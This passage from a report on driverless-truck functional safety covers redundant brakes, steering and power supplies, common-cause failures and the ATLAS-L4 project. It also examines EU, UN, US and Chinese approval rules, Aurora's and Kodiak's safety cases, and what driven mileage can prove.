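| After any single fault, the truck can still brake at 2 m/s² on command | D | B(D) | B(D) |
| The truck does not brake fully without a command | C | C | C |

Engineers can split the first requirement if the channels are sufficiently independent, because either channel can meet it alone. The split would be invalid if the requirement were to brake at 5 metres per second squared and the second channel could achieve only 3.

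The second requirement gets its ASIL C from the aFAS rating for unwanted full braking. A second channel adds risk because a fault in either one can apply the brakes. Both channels therefore keep ASIL C, and any component that serves both requirements must also meet it. The channels' failure rates add up, so if each brakes without a command at a rate of 60 FIT, the total is 120 FIT, above the ASIL C limit of 100 FIT. A fault in a component that decides which channel is in control can stop both from working, so that component keeps ASIL D unless the design does without it, for instance by using a mechanical valve that passes on the higher of the two air pressures.

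A typical semi-trailer has only one electronic brake controller. If it fails, compressed air from the tractor still applies the trailer's brakes, but without anti-lock control. Operators swap trailers frequently, so a tractor with redundant systems will often pull a trailer not designed for driverless operation. Engineers must either show that the truck can stop without jackknifing after the trailer's controller fails, or restrict which trailers it may pull.

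### A second steering motor, or steering with the brakes

The most direct backup for steering is a second motor. Truck News' *ZF supplying redundant steering system to autonomous truck maker Kodiak AI* (2025) reports that Kodiak ordered 100 steering systems with redundant components from ZF. Kodiak had introduced ZF's redundant steering actuators with its sixth-generation truck in January 2024. If the first actuator fails, the truck switches to the second. A ZF manager described the aim as "fail-safe steering systems", although most engineers would call a system that keeps steering with a second actuator fail-operational.

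The order shows that a developer can buy such steering in commercial quantities. The announcement includes no changeover time, so it does not show whether the second actuator would take over within the 1.1 seconds available in the bend.

A backup that does nothing in normal driving can also fail unnoticed. If its failure rate is 1,000 FIT and nobody tests it for a year of 3,000 driving hours, there is a 0.3% chance that it has failed by the end of that year. Testing it before each ten-hour trip keeps the chance of an undetected failure at any point in the trip below about one in 100,000.

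The brakes can also steer the truck. If the left wheels brake harder than the right, the truck turns left. This method needs no second steering motor, but it slows the truck. A braking force of 20 kilonewtons on one side decelerates a 40-tonne truck at 0.5 metres per second squared, so from 80 km/h it would stop within 500 metres. That is enough to reach the hard shoulder but not an exit 5 kilometres away, unless the engine supplies power to overcome the braking force.

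Steering with the brakes also links two functions that usually have separate backups, because a truck that has lost its steering motor depends on the brakes for both direction and speed. According to *Approach for a holistic and quantified Risk Assessment of Actuator Failures*, engineers still mostly develop safety concepts separately for each type of actuator. A brake team could show that its system survives any single brake fault without considering that the truck may be using the brakes to steer.

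### Two power supplies

A second motor or brake controller doesn't help if it loses power at the same time as the first. Bosch's *Gear up vehicle powernets for future mobility*, a white paper on vehicles in general, cites figures from the German motoring club ADAC, which attributes more than half of breakdowns to the power supply, and over 40% of those to a failing low-voltage battery.

Bosch describes splitting an ASIL D power supply into two channels, each rated ASIL B(D). A fuse protects the wiring but generally melts too slowly to prevent a voltage drop elsewhere. If a cab heater short-circuits, the voltage can fall far enough to restart the brake computer before the fuse melts. An electronic switch disconnects the faulty part much faster. Bosch sells such switches, so it has an interest in recommending them, but slow fuses are a real problem for a truck that cannot stop without electricity.

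The backup supply also needs enough energy for the chosen manoeuvre. If steering, braking and computing draw 2 kilowatts, an 11-second stop uses about 6 watt-hours and a five-minute drive to an exit uses 167. Running the hazard lights and radio at 200 watts for two hours afterwards uses 400 watt-hours, so warning other drivers may need a larger battery than stopping the truck.

The 2018 edition lets engineers treat the power supply as a separate item with its own targets for random hardware failures. Bosch welcomes this because the power supply team no longer has to coordinate its figures with the steering and brake teams. But if the steering and its power supply are each allowed to cause a loss of steering at nearly 10 FIT, the total can approach 20 FIT. The truck would then exceed the ASIL D limit for loss of steering even though each item met its own target.

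VDA 450, a recommendation from the German car industry association, gives more detailed guidance on power supplies than ISO 26262 does. It covers the division of failure budgets and the time limits for emergency operation. Bosch, which helped write it, expects other countries to adopt it as a reference.

### Failures that defeat both channels

A single cause can disable two elements. ISO's examples include water flooding a compartment that contains two control units and an overvoltage destroying two microcontrollers on the same supply. On a truck, a burst front tyre could tear through both sets of brake cables if they run side by side, or moisture could freeze in the valves of both air circuits at the same time. Using two different designs protects against some shared causes, but ISO notes that this does not guarantee independence.

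These shared causes matter far more than independent failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each steering channel fails at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that the second channel also fails is about one in 320 million during an 11-second stop and one in 12 million during a five-minute drive to an exit. But if one in a hundred failures also disables the other channel, the truck loses all steering at a rate of 10 FIT, which uses up the entire ASIL D budget.

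Random failure of the second channel is therefore a weak reason to stop in the lane instead of driving on to an exit. A better reason is that whatever disabled the first channel, such as water or an overheating cable, may reach the second within minutes. To set the limit on emergency operation, engineers need to know how such damage spreads, which they cannot learn from failure rates for individual components.

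### ATLAS-L4

The German project ATLAS-L4 combined most of these backups in one motorway truck, intended to carry freight between logistics centres at Level 4. The project started in January 2022 with twelve partners, around 150 engineers and a total budget of 59.1 million euros, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Goal achieved*.

MAN integrated the vehicle and set up the control centre. Bosch supplied a fault-tolerant steering system, and LEONI worked on the power supply and wiring. Knorr-Bremse developed redundant brakes that could also steer the truck. The other partners were the remote-driving company Fernride, the test-tool maker BTC Embedded Systems, the inspection company TÜV SÜD, the motorway operator Autobahn GmbH, the security institute Fraunhofer AISEC, the traffic research institute WIVW, and the technical universities of Munich and Braunschweig. All the backups required changes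 to the platform, so the truck is closest to case 4 of the five architectures Mohan and colleagues compared.

In April 2024, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority gave MAN the first Level 4 test permit issued to a commercial vehicle maker. The truck then drove on public motorways, always with a safety driver aboard. Fraunhofer AISEC states that the braking system allows safe operation "in any situation" but gives no failure rates, changeover times or stopping distances. The test drives show that the partners could build and integrate the equipment, but they are weak evidence that it would stop the truck unaided, because the safety driver was a further backup.

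BTC's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Büker, Teige and Brockmeyer, 2025), explains that the prototype operated legally at Level 2, with the safety driver responsible. In 2023 the consortium therefore shifted the focus of its test concept to a purely virtual truck with no driver, which it called the "L4 Ghost Truck".

The tests concerned the software that plans the truck's path and assumed ideal sensors. They used four scenarios:

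- a vehicle cuts in from the left;
- the vehicle ahead moves out to the left;
- the truck follows a vehicle travelling at constant speed;
- the truck approaches a slow or stationary vehicle, such as the end of a queue.

None of the four includes a failure of the brakes, steering or power supply, so they can show whether the software plans a sensible path, but not whether a truck with such a failure can follow it.

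MAN and TÜV SÜD also drove the scenarios on a test track. BTC repeated them in simulation with the same planning software, replaying the other vehicle's recorded movements, and compared the truck's speed and following distance. Büker and colleagues describe the simulated and measured curves as qualitatively similar, which was enough to show that the software connections worked but not that the simulation could replace track tests. They also found deviations that were probably relevant and suspected wrong settings in the simulation and the planning software. They conclude that engineers need to reduce such deviations before using the method in practice.

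BTC was responsible only for test methods, and the suppliers may have tested their own equipment thoroughly. But no partner appears to have published the results of injecting faults into the truck's brakes or steering.

### Keep driving or only stop

How much backup equipment a vehicle needs depends on what it has to do after a fault. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) modelled a generic Level 4 vehicle with eight sensors and ten other elements, including two computers and two power supplies. They tested it in six urban conditions, such as night, rain and fog.

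After a fault, the vehicle had to either keep driving with reduced performance or only carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The requirements were stricter if it kept driving. Perception, for example, had to retain 70% of the original design's performance if the vehicle continued, but 50% if it only had to stop.

The original design had to keep the vehicle driving after any sensor fault. It passed the check on overall performance but failed in six cases when the researchers checked each direction separately. The largest shortfall was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radar had failed. A total that combines all the sensors can hide this kind of gap, because a rear sensor cannot detect objects ahead.

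The researchers then varied the response to five types of sensor fault, and the design passed in only four of the 32 combinations. With the hardware unchanged, it first passed when camera, lidar and radar failures each led to a stop. Removing sensors one at a time caused 292 additional failures of the directional check under the original policy, compared with 73 when all five types of fault led to a stop.

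The result supports both sides of the dispute. If stopping is acceptable, engineers can meet the requirements with less hardware, much as the existing guidance on emergency operation implies. If the vehicle must keep driving, the same design can fail. The study does not establish whether stopping or driving on is safer, because it does not model the danger of a vehicle stopped in traffic. It also leaves out the cost of towing and lost operating time.

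Ferreira and Fallahi chose all the performance figures and thresholds for illustration and did not test trucks or motorway driving. They also assumed that a steering or brake failure always leads to a stop, so they did not examine whether a vehicle could drive on to an exit after such a failure. For a truck that needs 123 metres to stop, half of the original perception performance might not be enough even for the stopping manoeuvre.

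### Tests that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be published fault-injection tests on trucks, in which engineers disable one power supply, steering motor or brake controller at 80 km/h. They would test on straights and in bends, with full and empty trailers, and on dry and slippery surfaces. For each test, they would report how long the backup took to take over, how far the truck strayed sideways and its stopping distance. The tests should include faults that affect several systems at once, such as a lost power supply that leaves one brake channel to slow and steer the truck.

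To show a 99% success rate at 95% confidence, engineers would need to run 299 tests without a failure for each combination of fault and conditions. This is practical for a few important faults but not for every combination. Simulation could cover more, but engineers would first have to show that it matches track tests better than it did in ATLAS-L4.

If trucks designed to ISO 26262 and its availability guidance held their lane and stopped within the specified limits after a fault, that would be good evidence that the standard can handle functions that must not switch off. The standard's critics would have the stronger case if the brakes, steering and power supply each met their own requirements but failed together on the truck.

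Track tests cannot show how dangerous it is to stop in a lane. To find out, researchers would need operators' records of where their trucks stopped after real faults, how long they stayed there and how often another vehicle hit them.

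## What regulators and driverless truck operators accept as proof of safety

After finishing its hazard analyses and track tests, a developer still has to convince others that the truck is ready to drive with an empty cab. It can offer conformity with ISO 26262, an independently reviewed safety case, or a record of driving on the road. Governments differ in which of these they ask for and in whether anyone checks it before the truck runs without a driver.

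Conformity with ISO 26262 is hard for outsiders to judge because no public body awards it and ISO does not certify products. For work at ASIL D, the standard requires an assessor who is independent of the development team in management, resources and release authority, but who may work for the same company. Private firms also sell certificates, usually for a component or a development process rather than a whole truck.

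### Approval in the European Union

In the EU, an authority must approve a driverless truck before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicle categories M and N, which include heavy trucks. It allows approval only for certain uses, and the one that suits motorway freight is "hub-to-hub", a predefined route with a fixed start and end.

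Under the regulation, the manufacturer has to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. It submits its safety concept, the scenarios it selected, its validation results and an explanation of how the truck handles faults. It also has to run a safety management system, meaning its own procedures for finding and controlling risks. The national approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, assesses all this. After approval the manufacturer keeps reporting data from vehicles in use.

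The regulation defines functional safety almost exactly as ISO 26262 does, and its term "operational safety" covers much the same hazards as ISO 21448. It requires assessors to be competent to audit against ISO 26262, but it does not require the truck to conform to either standard. A manufacturer could in principle present its fault analysis in another form, but the assessors will have trained on HARAs and ASILs.

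Two of the definitions affect how a truck can work. Under the first, a vehicle with both a driving seat and an ADS may switch between the driver and the ADS only at a standstill. The truck in the Swedish ESPLANADE project, which a driver took to the motorway before handing over, would have to stop before the handover. Under the second, a remote operator may not drive the truck, but may ask the ADS to move it at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby once it has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre. A truck stranded in a motorway lane could cover 100 metres to a lay-by in a minute, if it still had enough steering, braking and vision. On a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, about ten would have to avoid the truck during that minute, compared with 200 if it waited 20 minutes for help.

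The EU approval scheme also limits driverless trucks to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, removes this limit for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h but keeps it for hub-to-hub trucks.

The limit slows the collection of road evidence, but a manufacturer could still come close to the hours it needs. If it registered 1,500 trucks at the start of every year and each drove 3,000 hours annually, the fleet would accumulate 27 million hours in three years. The manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to support a claim that its trucks meet the EU's indicative limit of one death in ten million hours.

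### Permission to drive in Germany

The EU regulation leaves traffic and safe operation to the member states, so EU approval of the ADS does not determine where the truck may drive. Germany passed a law for this in 2021 and issued an ordinance in 2022, and both apply to trucks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the vehicle's operating permit, and the federal state's authorities approve the area where it will run. The manufacturer must supply a risk assessment and a functional safety concept.

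The German law also requires the operator to appoint a technical supervisor, who can remotely switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres that the truck proposes. The operator must inspect the vehicle every 90 days, which gives it a chance to find a failed backup in the brakes or steering.

The German test permit for MAN's ATLAS-L4 truck was evidence only that the authority considered supervised testing acceptable, not that the truck was ready to drive with no one in the cab.

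### The United Nations regulation

Many countries outside the EU also base vehicle approval on UN regulations. The UN forum that writes them adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. It covers goods vehicles of every weight, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online database of vehicle rules. It requires manufacturers to have a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these documents and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

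Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty behind UN regulations gives governments six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation cannot take effect before late December 2026, and January 2027 is more likely. Autonomous Vehicle International had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. Once in force, it will still not apply everywhere, because governments may reject a regulation, or accept it and decline to apply it from the date it takes effect (United Nations, 2026).

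A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, is for countries such as the United States and China that do not take part in the UN approval system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists its main requirements, including a safety case, monitoring after launch, and a combination of virtual, track and road tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the text took roughly ten years to finalise and sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must meet. The regulation binds companies only once a country writes it into national law.

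### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that a new vehicle meets the federal safety standards and do not need approval. NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. None of the federal standards requires compliance with ISO 26262. In voluntary guidance from 2017, NHTSA mentions functional safety standards as good practice and invites developers to publish a safety self-assessment, which it neither requires nor approves.

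*NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* (Chemello, 2026) reports that NHTSA dropped the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles with an ADS in June 2026 and plans new procedures for testing their braking. Testers normally press the pedal and measure how far the vehicle travels before stopping, so a vehicle without a pedal needs another way to receive the braking command.

The federal standard for trucks with air brakes, FMVSS 121, requires most loaded tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres). It also includes a braking test with a failure in a part that holds compressed air. A converted tractor that keeps its brake pedal can pass both tests with a person pressing the pedal. Passing shows that the brakes respond to a command, but does not show what happens if the computer that issues the command in driverless operation stops working. Engineers would have to disable the computer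 during the test to find that out.

A second federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, regulates the companies that run trucks. One of its rules required drivers to set out warning triangles behind a stopped truck. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation recently let driverless trucks use beacons on the cab instead. The change removes a task that needed a person, but it does not require the company to show how reliably the truck reaches a safe place to stop.

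### Texas and California

States decide whether trucks may drive on their roads without a human driver. Texas matters most in practice because Aurora and Kodiak launched their driverless services there. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles. To get it, a company must declare that its trucks can obey traffic law, meet federal standards, record their data and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It must also supply a plan for police and fire crews. The department can suspend the authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public. The law does not require a safety case or mention ISO 26262.

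California did not allow tests of heavy driverless trucks until April 2026. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive permits. The permits came in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the new rules, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Kodiak's permit is for testing with a driver aboard, so it does not show that California considers the truck ready to run without one.

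California also treats test mileage as evidence of safety. Under its April 2025 draft rules, developers of heavy trucks would have to complete 500,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next. That is enough to expose frequent problems while a driver is there to correct them, but far too little to measure how often a truck would cause a fatal crash.

Congress may replace the state rules. Fong reports that a bill to create a national framework for driverless trucks has become part of the Build America 250 Act, which was still going through Congress in September.

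### China

China has adopted ISO 26262 as a national standard, GB/T 34590, but the "T" marks it as recommended, so the law does not generally require manufacturers to follow it. In November 2023 four ministries opened a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Manufacturers apply together with an operator, and officials review the vehicle before it may use selected roads. Under guidelines the transport ministry issued the following month, an automated truck carrying freight should in principle have a safety officer aboard. These guidelines are more restrictive about trucks with no one aboard than the rules in Texas.

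| Place | Position in early December 2026 | Who checks before driverless use |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Approval rules in force for hub-to-hub trucks, with a limit on numbers | National approval authority or its testing organisation |
| Germany | Law and ordinance in force | Federal authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area |
| United Nations | Regulation No. 185 adopted but not yet in force | Approval authority in each country that applies it |
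| United States, federal | Vehicle standards in force, with self-certification | Nobody in advance |
| Texas | Authorisation law in force | State department, mainly on the company's declarations |
| California | Truck testing rules in force, with a lawsuit pending | State department, one stage at a time |
| China | Pilot programme and local permits | Ministries and local authorities |

### Aurora's safety case

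Aurora published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora drew on UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases, among other sources.

Evidence from ISO 26262, such as failure rates and fault-injection test results, can mainly support the claim that the truck is fail-safe. The claim that the truck is proficient needs other evidence, such as how early it detects a stopped van at night. The claim that it is trustworthy also covers the company, including whether employees can raise concerns and whether managers act on them.

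The framework states which claims Aurora aims to prove, but not whether it has proved them. It lists no failure rates, takeover times or stopping distances. Aurora's totals of nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests show how much work it did, but not how many of those tests disabled a steering motor or how far the truck drifted when that happened.

### Kodiak's readiness score

Kodiak publishes a running score called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which is the percentage of claims and evidence in a safety case that it considers "materially complete" (Kodiak AI, 2026). Kodiak writes a separate safety case for each operating environment. It has finished the one for industrial sites in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, and is working on another for motorways.

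The motorway score was 84% in February 2026, 91% in July and 93% at the end of August. By the end of October it had reached 99%, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on Kodiak's latest safety report. Kodiak plans to remove the person from its motorway trucks only when the safety case is complete. It intends to do so before the end of the year, on a route it drives for IKEA.

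A score of 99% means that 99% of the items in the safety case are complete, not that the truck is 99% safe or has a 1% chance of crashing. If the case had 2,000 items, 20 would still be open, and any one of them could be a fault that leaves the truck without brakes. The company also decides what goes on the list and when an item is complete. The score rose by about 1.5 points a month between February and August, then by three points a month until the end of October. The rise could have sped up because many planned tests finished together or because people relaxed their judgement as the launch date approached, and the published percentages don't show which.

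Kodiak released a new safety self-assessment on 1 December 2026, its first update since 2020, when it had ten trucks, each with a safety driver. FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics releases safety report on self-driving technology* describes the 2020 version, which explained why Kodiak had chosen motorways over city streets and why it put safety before a smooth ride. By December 2026 Kodiak had run trucks with empty cabs for almost two years on the basis of that version. NHTSA's guidance is voluntary, so nothing obliged Kodiak to update the document sooner.

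According to CFi.CN, the new report describes a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of events are to end in harm. That puts Kodiak closer to supporters of numerical limits than to developers who rely only on ASILs. To judge the result, a reader would need the probabilities, the data behind them and the limit Kodiak considers acceptable.

Kodiak AI (2025) mentions ISO 26262 when discussing the chipmaker NXP's processors, which comply with the standard. Kodiak still has to check the supplier's assumptions about the vehicle and show that the truck as a whole meets its safety goals. A buyer who sees "ISO 26262-compliant" in an announcement should therefore check whether it refers to a component or the whole truck.

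### What outsiders have examined

The best-publicised outside evaluation of Kodiak looked at how its trucks drive. Kodiak AI's *Kodiak’s Self-Driving Trucks Achieve Top Score in Nauto Driver Safety Evaluation* reports that Nauto, a company that sells safety technology to fleets, gave them 98 out of 100, which tied for the highest score among more than 1,000 commercial fleets.

Nauto's score summarises driving events and behaviour, so it is reasonable evidence that the trucks drive carefully when everything works. But a truck whose backup steering had failed months earlier would get the same score as long as the main steering kept working, so the score cannot replace a review of the safety case.

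Reviewing a safety case is also difficult for people with full access. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) finds that developers have put considerable effort into building safety cases, but that systematic methods for evaluating them remain underdeveloped. It proposes comparing the argument with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, and assessing the quality of the evidence separately. The lack of methods is also a problem for the European and UN approach, because an authority can require a safety case without having a reliable way to tell whether it is sound or merely persuasive.

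### PACCAR's request for an observer

A disagreement between PACCAR and Aurora is a useful test of the American system. In May 2025, PACCAR asked for a person in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora had already concluded from its safety case that the same truck did not need one.

No public authority was responsible for deciding between PACCAR and Aurora. A tractor can meet every federal standard for a truck with a driver even if its manufacturer objects to running it without one, and driverless use requires no separate federal approval that would reveal the objection. PACCAR could press its view because it made the truck and Aurora wanted to keep working with it. A developer that bought used tractors and converted them would have no manufacturing partner to satisfy.

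The EU would handle the question differently. Its regulation requires an authority to approve the whole vehicle as well as the ADS, so the application would include prototype parts in the brakes or steering. The authority might still miss a weakness that only the manufacturer knew about, but the manufacturer would have to sign the documents.

The dispute does not prove that the truck was unsafe. PACCAR did not publish a fault or a failure rate, and a manufacturer may also want an observer to limit its liability or protect its reputation. Aurora had a commercial reason to call the observer unnecessary. To decide who was right, an engineer would need to know which parts were prototypes and what the truck would do if each one failed.

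If an observer in the cab could have stopped the truck in an emergency, miles driven with that observer aboard are weaker evidence of safety than miles driven with an empty cab.

### Miles driven and people killed

*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Paxton does not say these miles were driverless, but the figure is consistent with the more than 250,000 driverless miles Aurora had reported in January. Kodiak's customers had 37 driverless trucks by the end of September, and CFi.CN puts their total at about 58,000 paid hours of low-speed driverless work.

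In 2023, 5,472 people died in US crashes involving heavy trucks, according to a US Department of Transportation estimate that Kodiak cites. Large trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year there, which gives one death for every 60 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in 440,000 miles is 0.007. A driverless fleet as dangerous as the average truck would have a 99.3% chance of driving that distance without a death, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would have a 93% chance.

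| Distance without a death | Deaths expected at the human rate | Highest death rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 miles (Aurora, June 2026) | 0.007 | One in 147,000 miles |
| 10 million miles | 0.17 | One in 3.3 million miles |
| 180 million miles | 3 | One in 60 million miles |

Aurora added about 190,000 miles between January and June. At that pace it would need nearly 400 years to reach 180 million. But FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush aims to be producing Aurora trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. A thousand trucks each driving 150,000 miles a year would cover the distance in about 14 months. There could then be enough road data to tell whether driverless trucks are as safe as others, but only after a thousand of them had driven among the public for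 more than a year.

The comparison also favours the driverless fleet, because the national figure includes city streets, country roads, snow and badly maintained trucks, while Aurora chooses its routes and conditions. If trucks with human drivers were involved in one death per 120 million miles on the same motorways, the fleet would have to cover 360 million miles without a death. However, the count of 5,472 includes crashes that another driver caused, and a driverless truck cannot prevent all of those either.

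The road record is also weak evidence about faults. At an average of 50 mph, Aurora's 440,000 miles would have taken about 8,800 hours. A truck that violated a safety goal a thousand times as often as the ASIL D hardware target allows would probably still have had no violations in that time.

Aurora launched its converted International trucks in July, after driving those miles. Lockridge reports that the new trucks' hardware is cheaper and designed to last a million miles. The fleet's total mileage up to June was therefore less than half of what the hardware on one new truck is designed to last, and most of it came from earlier vehicles.

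### Using smaller crashes and safe stops

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence after fewer miles. American police record around half a million crashes involving large trucks each year, or about one for every 660,000 miles those trucks drive. A fleet with this average rate would have about 15 crashes in 10 million miles, and its chance of having eight or fewer is under 4%.

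This kind of comparison can work for driverless cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research body IIHS, reports fewer crashes than with human drivers. But Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by 2025, more than 200 times Aurora's total in June 2026. Its cars also drive mostly in cities, carry no trailer and stop in a much shorter distance, so their record does not show how safe driverless trucks are.

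Researchers have to count crashes the same way for driverless and human-driven trucks. IIHS notes that California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes with any property damage, and that NHTSA has required reports since 2021. A truck driver who scrapes a gatepost may never call the police, so comparing every scrape by a driverless truck with only the police-recorded crashes of human drivers would make the driverless truck look worse than it is.

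Crash reports also omit the event that matters most for functional safety, which is a truck stopping safely after a fault. The published totals for Aurora and Kodiak give distance or hours but not the number of these stops, which is the one part of the record that could already be informative. If Aurora's trucks stopped because of a fault once every 500 hours, they would have stopped about 18 times in 8,800 hours. From 18 stops, engineers could estimate with 95% confidence that the true rate was between one stop in 310 hours and one in 820. They could then calculate how often a truck would end up stationary in a motorway lane, and whether the traffic behind it could cope.

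### Whether companies can judge their own trucks

Developers have some good arguments for judging the safety of their own trucks. They know the software, the base vehicle and the test results far better than a government office could. An agency that had to check thousands of requirements would need years and many specialists, whom developers are also trying to hire. It would also have to start again with each software update. If it relied on a fixed test instead, developers would tune their trucks to pass it.

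A fatal crash could also end a company's driverless programme, and its customers may share the liability. Fong reports that freight brokers in the United States can now be liable for accidents caused by the carriers they book, and that the largest broker recently lost a $604 million case. Brokers and insurers therefore have a reason to ask for evidence of safety before they use or insure driverless trucks. Self-assessment has also delayed a launch. Aurora moved its driverless launch from the end of 2024 to the spring of 2025 because it had not finished its safety case.

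But liability works best on companies that can pay damages. A start-up that will run out of money next year unless it launches may see more danger in waiting than in an unlikely crash. Its managers could sincerely believe in their safety case and still count each doubtful item as satisfied. In September, Kodiak put its readiness score and year-end launch date in the same headline. That leads investors to expect an earlier launch when the score rises, and it gives the people who calculate the score a reason to be optimistic.

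Fong objects more broadly that companies present safety as a technical problem, when regulation backed by public investment is what makes roads safe. This is partly right for functional safety. An excellent brake controller is not enough if an operator skips inspections or pulls trailers the engineers never tested, and a regulator can check for both across every company. But regulation alone would not have found the assumptions about drivers in Scania's brake software, because finding them took engineers with access to the diagnostic specification.

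The mileage figures support outside review. With one death expected in 60 million miles, a fleet several times as dangerous as human drivers could run for years at today's scale before the deaths proved it. Authorities therefore cannot rely on letting companies launch and withdrawing permission at the first bad sign. The decision to run trucks with no one in the cab rests almost entirely on documents and tests, and Texas law lets the company that wrote the documents judge them.

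An authority could ask for the truck's fault-injection results, the assumptions behind each part of the base vehicle, the manufacturer's written agreement to driverless use, and a record of every stop after a fault since launch. A small team could check that much without reading all the safety evidence, and it would have seen PACCAR's objection before the first delivery.
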